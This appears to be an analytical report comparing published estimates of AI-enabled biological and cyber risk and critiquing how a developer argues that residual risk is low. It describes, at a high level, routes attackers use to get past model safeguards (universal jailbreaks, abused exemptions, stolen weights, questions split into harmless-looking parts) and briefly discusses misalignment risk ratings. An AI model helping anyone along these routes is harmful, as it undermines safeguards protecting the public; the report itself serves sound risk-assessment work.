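Righetti sets the last factor at 20% for everyone. The table shows the other inputs, with arrows where AI changes them, and the chance that each group contributes.

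| | Biology doctorates | Other science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Get past other obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

These central values give totals of 0.17% and 1.4%. Righetti's published figures are somewhat lower because he draws the inputs from ranges and reports the median of many simulations. His summary table labels the third input as the share of attackers caught or stopped, but using it that way would give 2.4% with AI, which is much further from his published total than 1.4% is.

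### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time, starting from 0.17%, shows where the increase comes from:

| Change | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| Science graduates able to make the virus rise from 1% to 11% | 0.57% |
| Biology doctorates able to make it rise from 20% to 40% | 0.29% |
| Everyone else able to make it rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.29% |
| Attempts double among people without biology doctorates | 0.23% |
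| All of these together | 1.4% |

The estimate depends most on the skill of science graduates. People with biology doctorates account for about 70% of the risk without AI, but only a tenth of the risk AI adds. Safeguards that stopped everyone else would therefore remove most of the added risk.

The rate of attempts contributes more uncertainty than the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. Righetti considers rates from a tenth to ten times his estimates plausible for both groups of scientists. Moving both rates together across that range changes the yearly chance with AI from 0.4% to 11%. His range of 10% to 40% for the chance that an attack starts an epidemic gives a yearly chance of 0.7% to 2.8%.

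The model also assumes that AI doesn't help attackers avoid being stopped, although the scenario includes help with attack planning. If AI raised the share of people without biology doctorates who get past other obstacles from 33% to 50%, the total would rise from 1.4% to about 2%.

The number of deaths is even less certain than the chance of an epidemic. Righetti's central figure for a successful attack is 2.5 million deaths, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. He estimates 14,000 expected deaths a year, the middle of a lopsided range from 1,200 to 305,000. A risk calculation needs the average, which is nearly 60,000 if the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, a common choice for quantities that vary by large factors.

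All these figures leave out new safeguards. If safeguards kept 80% of attackers from getting the model's help, only a fifth of the increase would remain, and the yearly chance would be about 0.32% instead of 1.0%.

### Forecasts with and without mitigations

Another approach is to ask people directly for the final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how it would change in 13 scenarios about AI's abilities. Of the experts, 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

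The median expert gave these answers:

- 0.3% with no special assumption.
- 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.
- 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza.
- 0.4% if AI gave non-experts that same ability but governments and companies adopted a package of mitigations.

Under the package, developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* mentions the 0.4% after the 1.5%, but the figure without mitigations that corresponds to the 0.4% is 1.25%. On that comparison, the package would remove nearly nine tenths of the increase over the baseline.

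Of these figures, the 0.4% is closest to an estimate of residual risk, but it doesn't show how much a developer's safeguards achieve without DNA screening. It is also conditional on screening laws that are mostly still proposals. And the panel had no test results for a particular set of safeguards, so it had to judge how well the mitigations would work.

The 1.5% is also not necessarily the current risk, even though AI has matched the virologists. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, whereas most participants expected this only after 2030. Because the scenario had AI passing the test by early 2026, much sooner than most expected, participants probably also inferred that AI in general was advancing quickly. That inference may account for part of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5%.

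### How a laboratory trial changed the forecasts

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey that shows how forecasters responded to real evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists alongside Active Site's laboratory trial. Participants forecast the trial's results and the chance of an outbreak in 2028. The definition of an outbreak was slightly broader than before because it also counted $1 trillion in damage. It explicitly included laboratory accidents, so the answers overstate the risk from deliberate misuse.

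The median was again 0.3%, although o3 had matched the virologists on the test months earlier. If the new panel had shared the first panel's views and known about o3's result, its median should have been closer to 1.5%. The two panels had different participants, and some members of the new one may not have known the result. Even so, the comparison suggests that a conditional forecast does not reliably predict what people will believe once the condition is met.

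Most participants expected AI to help novices more than it did:

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters gave new estimates of the outbreak risk, having seen the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change was reasonable even though the result was surprising, because the trial could not rule out moderate uplift.

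The participants also considered hypothetical results for a future trial. If AI raised novices' success on the core tasks from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of outbreak risk would be 0.7%, a little over twice the original figure. Righetti's model gives a similar result. Multiplying the skill of everyone without a biology doctorate by five, and changing nothing else, raises his total about 2.2-fold. The total rises less than fivefold because trained biologists, whose skill stays the same, account for most of his baseline.

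### Anthropic's figures for novel weapons

Anthropic's estimates concern a different danger, a weapon that could do far more damage than any past catastrophe of this kind, including COVID-19. The likely attacker would be a well-resourced programme with expert help. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that a disaster would occur only if someone tried to build such a weapon, succeeded, and then released it deliberately or by accident. It thought each step plausible but all three together highly unlikely. It based its "low" risk rating on the limited abilities of Claude Opus 4.6, because it had not yet extended its safeguards to all the uses involved.

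By August that argument had changed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now says its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers. It also changed its threshold from AI that can "significantly help" them to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and says its models don't meet the new threshold. The case for low risk therefore depends more on how likely a programme is to try, succeed and use the result.

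thezvi reports these probabilities from the August Risk Report:

| Stage | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor attempts it | 1% | 10% |
| An attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| The weapon is used within a decade, if one exists | 5% | 20% |
| Product | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

The product of the three figures varies 400-fold, but it reaches the ends of that range only if all three are at their lowest or all are at their highest. If the figures were independent and each were uniformly distributed on a log scale across its range, 90% of the products would lie within a roughly 30-fold range. But the figures are probably not independent. thezvi points out that a large state would be much more likely to try if it expected to succeed. If AI made success more likely, attempts would probably rise too.

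The review also gives overall figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, exactly ten times the product at each end. That would fit about ten potential actors, though the review gives no number and asks how many there are. It also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps. Without figures for success with and without AI, the range can't be used to estimate how much risk a model adds or how much the safeguards remove.

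thezvi considers several of the inputs too low, especially the 5–20% for use, given past accidents. The top of the range is already serious. One in 50 per decade is 0.2% a year, and Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of COVID-19. In expected harm, that equals at least a 2% yearly chance of another COVID-19.

### Comparing the estimates

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives older forecasts for even larger disasters. For a genetically engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of the population, the forecast yearly chance during a future period of heightened danger is 0.08% based on the views of superforecasters and 0.58% based on those of domain experts.

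| Estimate | Event | Assumptions about AI and safeguards | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | A lone attacker starts an epidemic | Current baseline | 0.15% |
| Righetti | Same | AI helps with laboratory work and planning; no new mitigations | 1.0% |
| Reviewers of Righetti | Same | Same two cases | 0.1% and 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Whatever each expert expected | 0.3% |
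| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | Half of non-experts can make influenza | 1.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same | Same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | Same, or $1 trillion in damage | Whatever each person expected after the trial | 0.2% |
| *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* | Engineered pandemic that kills over 1% of people | Future period of heightened danger | 0.08% and 0.58% |
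| Anthropic, as thezvi reports | Use of a novel weapon worse than COVID-19 | Unclear | 0.0005% to 0.2% |

These numbers estimate different things, although several of them are close. A lone attacker is only one possible cause of a human-caused epidemic, so Righetti's 0.15% should be lower than the experts' 0.3%, as it is. The 2023 domain experts' estimate is harder to reconcile with the rest. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people, 800 times the death toll in the 2025 study, but their probability is almost twice as high. They were considering a more dangerous period, which may explain part of the difference.

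Estimates with similar yearly probabilities can also imply very different numbers of expected deaths. The 2023 superforecasters gave only a 0.08% chance of a pandemic that kills over 1% of people, but their figures imply about 330,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. About two thirds of those expected deaths come from pandemics that kill more than a tenth of humanity. Righetti's damage range excludes such pandemics because it stops at 10 million deaths.

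### How reliable are the forecasts?

The 2024 review *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded that studies of this risk were at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. Expert forecasts don't solve this problem, because the experts rely on the same thin evidence. Righetti notes that specialists have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents, even when using similar models.

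A median can hide such disagreement. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of participants put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. The average is also sensitive to single answers. If one of the 77 participants changed an answer from near zero to 20%, the average would rise by 0.26 percentage points, almost as much as the median. Righetti's median comes from only eleven reviewers, and replacing two or three of them could change it considerably.

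The choice of panel may also affect the estimates. The 2025 study recruited some of its experts from AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks, which may attract people who already worry about this risk. But the study's superforecasters gave similar answers, which suggests that the experts' prior concern doesn't explain the whole result.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen, is harder to rule out. Righetti's reviewers gave their estimates while reviewing his report, so their agreement is weak support for his figures. In the survey about the laboratory trial, forecasts moved much closer together after participants saw both the results and one another's answers. Parry and colleagues describe this as greater consensus. Some of the change may come from learning and some from conformity, and the survey can't separate the two. The estimates also overlap in their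 sources, since the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey that informed Righetti's model.

The hardest problem is that nobody can check the accuracy of the main forecasts soon. A decade without an epidemic would do little to show whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, since the chance of such a decade is 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher. Even forecasts of more common events can be difficult to check. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. Al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out chemical attacks in 2007, but whether they count depends on how large an attack the experts had in mind.

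Researchers can instead score forecasts of intermediate steps, as Parry and colleagues did with the trial. The 15 most accurate participants gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the full group's 0.3%. This is some reason to prefer a lower number, but predicting what novices do in a laboratory is a different skill from predicting how many people will attempt mass murder. Researchers also can't correct for a simple bias, because the 2025 panel underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, while the later panel overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

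Righetti defends numerical estimates on the grounds that companies and governments have to make these decisions anyway, and that a model helps people see which assumptions they disagree about. He has published his model as an online calculator so that readers can enter their own assumptions. Someone who accepts his other inputs but thinks attempts are ten times rarer in every group would get about 0.1% a year with AI instead of 1.0%, and could then argue about the evidence for that one input.

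## Published estimates for cyberattacks

Because cyberattacks are frequent, researchers can use many recorded events to estimate damage in dollars per year, whereas most biological estimates give the chance of a single disaster. Between January 2020 and May 2023, for example, criminals carried out about 1,700 attacks in the United States with LockBit, a brand of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). They collected $91 million, or roughly $53,000 per attack. Murray and colleagues point out that recorded losses can show when an estimate of yearly damage is wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses don't change, its makers know they have to review it.

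One count gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If 3,000 criminals were responsible, each would have made more than 400 attempts a day, so the count probably includes automated scans or emails.

### SaferAI's nine models

The research organisation SaferAI published the most detailed cyber estimates in December 2025. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* covers nine kinds of attack, ranging from an amateur who redirects invoice payments to a leading state that steals weapons designs. Each model multiplies four inputs:

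yearly damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

This is the basic formula with the number of attempts split into two parts. An attack succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, so the chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. The researchers take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to achieve during a break-in.

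The researchers first set a baseline without AI, then link the inputs to two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers rank the problems by difficulty and ask experts how each input would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given problem and all the easier ones.

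They put these questions to people in a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, learn what others think and then revise their answers. The experts met online between two rounds of private estimates, whereas the classic version keeps them anonymous. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and nine took part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, each with a range, because there were ten inputs and five problems from each benchmark.

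The answers go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which each quantity's probabilities depend on the quantities that feed into it. An analyst sets the benchmark scores, and a Monte Carlo simulation produces a distribution for yearly damage. Each run takes all its inputs from the same expert, so the simulation preserves any tendency for experts who are pessimistic about one input to be pessimistic about the others.

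### Ransomware against a small company

SaferAI used human experts for only one of the nine models. That model covers a gang of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal data and lock files.

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started with about 700 groups and individuals who use rented ransomware. They assumed that 200 of these are ten-person gangs, that 80 of the 200 attack companies of this size, and that 32 of the 80 both steal data and lock files. About ten of those 32 would break in through a software flaw, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

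The number of attacks was also uncertain. Staffing limits suggested 150 a year per gang, past successes suggested 350, and the income a gang would need to keep going suggested 400. The researchers chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. Their most likely values for the steps are:

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious software | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
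| Find important systems | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather data | 90% |
| Keep remote control | 90% |
| Copy the data out | 85% |
| Lock the files | 80% |
| Get paid | 30% |

The probabilities of the first nine steps multiply to 6.4%. Ten gangs making 200 attacks each a year would therefore lock the files of about 128 companies, and about 38 would pay. At the $100,000 ransom the gangs aim for, payments would total $3.8 million a year. Total damage would be higher, because victims also lose business and have to repair their systems whether or not they pay.

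These figures use the most likely value of each input, but expected damage depends on averages. The range for the number of gangs is lopsided, so the average is about 14, although the most likely number is 10. The average number of attacks per gang is about 230. Using averages gives roughly 3,100 attacks a year instead of 2,000, which is one reason to run a simulation instead of multiplying the most likely values.

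Suppose, with invented figures, that AI raises the first three chances in the table to 70%, 60% and 80%. The overall chance of success is then 1.6 times as high. If AI also leads to 25% more gangs and 20% more attacks per gang, the number of companies with locked files rises from 128 to 307 a year.

### What the models found

The AI available in late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine risk models. The largest proportional rise was in phishing by amateurs. No single input explained the increases across all nine, and the number of attacks per attacker was never the largest contributor.

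That last result may be wrong. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic investigated in 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. At that pace, one person would extort about 200 organisations a year, which matches the number of attacks in SaferAI's baseline for a gang of ten. This is a single case and involves a different kind of extortion, but it suggests that AI can greatly increase the number of attacks.

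Expected damage fell in the other two models, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Part of the fall probably comes from how SaferAI produced the estimates. For eight of the nine models, it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists instead of using human experts. These simulated experts sometimes gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. For example, replacing the range of 1 to 40 gangs with 8 to 12 would lower the average from about 14 to 10, even though the most likely value stayed the same.

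SaferAI compared the two kinds of expert on the small-company ransomware model:

| | Human experts | Simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chances of success | – | Within 6% of the humans on average, and never more than 15% away |
| Numbers of attackers and attacks, and damage | Varied widely | Up to 70% lower than the humans |
| Increase in total damage from AI | Much larger, in places by more than a factor of ten | Smaller |
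| Effect of a more capable AI | Damage always rises | Damage sometimes falls |

Differences in the estimated quantities can account for most of the gap. An estimator who put the number of gangs, the attacks per gang and the damage per attack each 70% lower would get a total damage 37 times lower. The other eight models may therefore understate the effect of AI, although one human specialist reviewed their values for implausible answers.

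The human panel is an imperfect benchmark. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The average increase was above the range covering the middle half of the human estimates because a minority of very high values pulled it up. SaferAI advises against using its numbers for decisions without further validation.

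The benchmark scores are also out of date. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench. The late-2025 estimates assume an AI that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, but models have since become much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. SaferAI's other setting assumes an AI that can solve even the hardest problems SaferAI selected, and is probably a better guide to late 2026. Once a model reaches that level, an analyst using this method can't distinguish it from a more capable one, and would need harder tests and a new round of expert estimates.

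### Adding safeguards to the estimate

SaferAI's risk models leave out safeguards and assume that attackers can use all of the AI's capabilities. The researchers justify this with reports that people can still jailbreak leading AI models. They suggest that a later version could include the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access (b in the basic formula) as a multiplier.

That factor should apply only to the damage AI adds, because gangs can still attack companies without AI. In the invented example, AI raises the number of companies with locked files by 179 a year, from 128 to 307. If 20% of gangs get past the safeguards, the increase shrinks to 36 and the total is 164. Multiplying all 307 by 20% would give 61, less than half the number without AI.

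The 20% is a share of gangs, not queries. The increase will be larger than 36 if the gangs that get past the safeguards are those that attack most often.

### Computer worms

Besides frequent attacks, cyber risk includes worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. A single worm can cause more damage than thousands of ordinary attacks. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion in damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. They think worst-case versions of either could have cost about $100 billion.

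Both worms relied on attack code developed by the US National Security Agency, and attackers had used it in both within two months of its leak in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that the main obstacle to such a worm is developing what they call an elite exploit, and that other parts of the work are much easier. An elite exploit is code that can take control of widely used software and spread without any action by the user.

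Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered a survey in waves between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 people in each wave. They read a draft of the report and estimated the risk in two scenarios. In one, AI improved no further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that frontier AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits, each working alone and full-time for three months. The default assumption was that developers had published the models' weights without safeguards.

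In the second scenario, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms that year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti also built a model based on attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage. Its result was an increase of roughly $1–10 billion a year, counting only the first major attack.

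The direct estimates are high by historical standards. Damage from WannaCry and NotPetya together averages about $1.2 billion a year over 2017–2025. A fivefold rise in expected damage to $20 billion implies a baseline of $4 billion a year, more than three times that average. Respondents could justify the difference by allowing for a much worse worm, since a 3% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack adds $3 billion. The estimates therefore depend heavily on an event that has never happened, as the biological estimates do.

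The survey's median expert and median superforecaster both thought that keeping models private, with refusals and protection against jailbreaks, would reduce the risk compared with publishing them unguarded. They disagreed widely about how much. Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Several doubted that a four-month head start for vetted defenders before publication was long enough.

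In a model like this one, a safeguard lowers the share of hackers who can develop an elite exploit. The chance of an attack falls by a smaller percentage than that share, because one successful hacker is enough. Suppose 25 of 100 willing hackers have the ability, and each of the 25 has a 5% chance of releasing a worm in a given year. The chance of at least one worm that year is 72%. If safeguards stop 80% of the capable hackers, five remain and the chance falls to 23%, a reduction of about two thirds.

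The survey's median expert expected AI to reach the 25% level in 2031, and its median superforecaster expected this in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti found it difficult to rule out that a model of that ability would already qualify if published without safeguards. They didn't consider the condition met, because Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong cyber safeguards. If they are right, restrictions on access may now be keeping the actual risk below the level in their high-risk scenario.

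### Thresholds that change with the evidence

Most AI companies define their thresholds for dangerous cyber capability in words, such as the ability to automate attacks on well-defended targets. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, found that many of these thresholds rest on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have little connection to evidence of harm. They propose using Bayesian networks to set thresholds in terms of estimated risk. They work through phishing as an example but don't recommend a single limit.

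Such a network can combine different kinds of evidence and update its estimate as more arrives. Jackson and colleagues list red-team results as a possible input, so a developer could estimate residual risk by adding to the network a variable for how well its safeguards work.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that its safeguards are strong and let through 5% of gangs, and a 20% chance that they are weak and let through 60%. The expected share is 16%. A red team then finds a universal jailbreak, which had a 10% chance of being found if the safeguards were strong and a 70% chance if they were weak. The probability that they are weak rises to 64%, and the expected share of gangs that get through rises to 40%. In the ransomware example, the number of companies that AI adds to the yearly total rises from 29 to 72. If the developer had set a limit of 50, the model would now exceed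 it, although its abilities had not changed.

### Many small judgements or one large one

Critics of SaferAI's approach doubt that multiplying so many estimates is better than asking experts directly for the total. If ten inputs are each 20% too high, the result is about six times too high. Independent errors partly cancel out, so if each input were equally likely to be 20% too high or too low, the result would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. But experts who misjudge AI are likely to make similar mistakes about several inputs, and simulated experts based on the same AI model are even more likely to do so.

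Confidence shrinks in a similar way. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, and an analyst is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. Murray and colleagues accept that this problem partly applies to their method, but argue that they can still make confident claims about the total if they give each input a range and carry those ranges through the simulation. This works only if the ranges are wide enough and the model has the right structure.

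The structure of SaferAI's models may be the weaker point, because they treat the inputs as largely independent and hold defences constant. In reality, more criminals will take up an attack that becomes very profitable, and victims who lose enough money will improve their defences. An expert who estimates total damage can account for these reactions, at least roughly. Critics also warn that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how the answers fit together.

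SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that people asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind. They cite older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. A detailed model also shows which input causes a disagreement and which step of an attack defenders should concentrate on. But they concede that combining the answers may cancel the accuracy gained by asking narrower questions. They would like to collect estimates of both the total and the parts, and use the total to check the parts.

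The worm study did collect both, and the results were broadly similar in scale. This similarity only modestly supports either approach, because the respondents had read the same draft report before answering.

Checking the total can reveal problems that checking each input separately would miss. SaferAI's most likely values imply that each ransomware gang receives about four payments a year, worth about $380,000 in total. But the same paper assumes that a gang needs about 12 payments a year to keep going, and that its costs could plausibly be $100,000 a month. Gangs that lost that much money would soon disband, so at least one of the inputs is probably wrong, though each looks reasonable.

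## How developers argue in words that the remaining risk is low

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". It did not calculate a total, and gave no rate of attempts, chance of success or expected number of deaths. It cited Righetti's report, which contains yearly probabilities, but only for the general point that AI could make attacks with these weapons materially more likely.

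The argument concerns individuals and small groups with modest resources, and it treats weaker and stronger models separately.

### Weaker and stronger models

Anthropic makes an inability argument for its weaker models, claiming that they would add little risk even if an attacker had full access. In the two-day planning trial, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, compared with 25% for people with only the internet. The ratio of 1.7 was well below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its threshold for stricter protections.

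Anthropic still used judgment to decide which models got those protections. Claude Opus 4 got them even though its ratio of 2.53 was also below the threshold. On one set of virology tasks with a threshold of 0.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.76 and kept the lighter protections. That margin is small, so the case for lighter protections depends heavily on whether 0.8 is the right threshold.

Anthropic finds it hard to tell from test scores how much its stronger models would help attackers over a project lasting months, because it doesn't know how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about tacit knowledge, and the tests use safer substitutes for the dangerous tasks. It therefore doesn't claim that these models are unable to help, and its case for low risk depends on the safeguards.

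### Which jailbreaks matter

Anthropic focuses on lasting, high-quality universal jailbreaks because it assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Because of this assumption, b measures the chance of getting good help for long enough to finish a project.

The next claim is that such jailbreaks are rare. This claim depends on the classifier guards, because Anthropic says that well-known universal jailbreaks defeat the refusal training of most current models. The main evidence is that no universal jailbreak had become public in nine months, and that bounty hunters and red teams had privately found a limited number. Most of those seemed to make answers worse, but Anthropic's testing was limited and it redacted some of the details.

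Later results weaken the inference from the bounty programme. According to its safety roadmap, Anthropic built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties it ran between April and September 2026. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It needed one or two days, while the bounties ran for weeks or months. People may therefore have found few weaknesses more because of their own limits than because few existed. However, the comparison was made question by question, so it doesn't show how many universal jailbreaks exist. An attacker also might not be able to build such a system.

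Anthropic expects the classifiers to reduce the risk even if a single session gives most of the help, because they are also meant to block brief requests, but it is less confident of this. thezvi finds it plausible that only one or a few problems hold an attacker back, and that a single exchange could solve such a problem.

### Seven other ways to get help

After public jailbreaks, Anthropic considers seven other routes, all of which it thinks less likely:

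| Route | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a private universal jailbreak | "Plausible" | Extensive searches have found few, and most make answers worse |
| Buying one | Unlikely | Every other buyer would also have to keep it from Anthropic |
| Abusing an exemption | Unlikely, "though not implausible" | Anthropic vets these customers and monitors their use |
| Stealing the model for private use | Very challenging for most attackers | Security controls |
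| Using a stolen copy that someone else has spread | Unlikely | Someone must steal it and share it without Anthropic shutting it down |
| Redacted | Redacted | Redacted |
| Asking harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | Unlikely | The design of the classifiers limits this tactic |

Anthropic also published figures that help readers check the verdict on exemptions. One large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempted users, and a few hundred other people had exemptions. Since November 2025, large organisations have received exemptions for named employees who need them, instead of for the whole organisation. Anthropic offers models without classifiers on isolated government networks to any authorised user with a US Secret or Top Secret clearance. Millions of people hold such clearances, though far fewer would have access to the product.

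At Righetti's rate for people with biology doctorates, 10,000 exempted users would make about 0.003 attempts a year to build an epidemic weapon, or about one every 330 years. This supports calling the route unlikely at that company. The estimate doesn't cover an outsider who steals an employee's access key, or someone who takes a job there to get an exemption.

The list also omitted the contractor platforms, a route that was open at the time. Their discovery later led Anthropic to correct its rating. Anthropic had written that it expected periods without working classifiers to be rare, and that it would treat any such period as worse than one with a universal jailbreak available.

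thezvi raises a related objection to the August report's list of eight ways that a misaligned model could cause harm. Showing that a developer has dealt with the eight dangers it thought of says little about those it missed. The blogger is more willing to accept a list for weapons production, where the routes and obstacles may be easier to enumerate. The contractor platforms show that a developer can miss one there too.

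### What each step rests on

The argument covers every factor in the basic formula, with very different amounts of evidence for each.

| Step | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists have rarely used these weapons | N | Historical record, with no rate |
| A biological attack could be catastrophic | D | Comparison with past pandemics, including trillions of dollars in losses from COVID-19 |
| Weaker models give little help | p₁ − p₀ | Test data, with thresholds set by judgment |
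| Stronger models might give significant help | p₁ − p₀ | Test data, with high uncertainty about real attacks |
| Non-experts need sustained help | What counts towards b | Judgment, after consulting specialists |
| Effective public jailbreaks are rare | b | Data from bounties, red teams and web searches |
| Most known jailbreaks make answers worse | s | Limited testing, partly redacted |
| Other routes are unlikely | b, and the share of attackers who avoid the safeguards | Mostly judgment, with one route fully redacted |

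The data are most useful for b and for the model's abilities. The argument does not show how the factors combine, so a reader could accept every row and still not know whether to expect one catastrophe in a thousand years or one in a million years.

Developers can have good reason to redact an attack route, since describing it could help someone use it, but they could still publish a rough probability. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked its Mythos 5 model to review a draft of the August report's section on misalignment, with access to internal documents. The review included a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest and a similar objection, that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident when it could have given a more abstract account. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

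### Adding up unlikely routes

Suppose each of the seven other routes gives an attacker a 2% chance of getting the model's full help. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one route works is

1 − 0.98⁷ = 13%

In the invented case, with ten attempts a year and full uplift of 0.4 percentage points, one such route adds 0.0008 successes a year, or one every 1,250 years. All seven add 0.0053, or one about every 190 years. The total chance that an attacker can use at least one route would stay at 2% if the same attackers could use every route, and would reach 14% if no attacker could use more than one. If the redacted route had a 10% chance instead of 2%, the total would be 20%. The total doesn't include public jailbreaks.

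The result depends heavily on what "unlikely" means. In its August argument about novel weapons, Anthropic described three necessary steps as each "plausible but unlikely", and the ranges that thezvi reports for them run from 1% to 20%. Those steps are different events from the seven routes, but they show how much one phrase can cover:

| Chance for each route | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
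| 1% | 7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 20% | 79% |

In the argument about known weapons, an attacker must try, get help and succeed, so a catastrophe is less likely than any one of these steps. But the attacker can get help in several ways, and each additional way makes getting help more likely. A long list of unlikely routes is therefore a reason to calculate their combined probability, even though the list may sound reassuring.

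### Labels without a scale

Anthropic's February report rates four kinds of risk. It calls the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible". It rates novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The report then describes all four as low. It gives no range for any of these labels, so readers can't tell whether "not negligible" means a higher risk than "very low" alone or only adds a caution.

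A label can also reflect both the size of a risk and uncertainty about the estimate. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August, even though it thought its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating. The Mythos 5 review said senior staff had disagreed about the change. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 repeated the "low" rating and again attributed it to greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

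Raising a rating because of uncertainty can be reasonable. If an analyst sees a 90% chance that a yearly risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 1%, the average is about 0.11%, eleven times the most likely value. A verbal rating doesn't show whether Anthropic had an increase of that size in mind or a much smaller one.

Rules for combining labels are also missing. The August report claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. thezvi points out that this alone prevents the overall misalignment rating from being "very low". That follows if the overall risk must be at least as high as its largest part, but it doesn't show how many low risks would make a moderate one. Elsewhere, Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against one kind of hidden misalignment. It grades two as making the problem "unlikely" and two as making it "somewhat unlikely", and concludes that the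 problem is "very unlikely". This conclusion is sound if the four lines are largely independent, but it should be weaker if they depend on the same tests.

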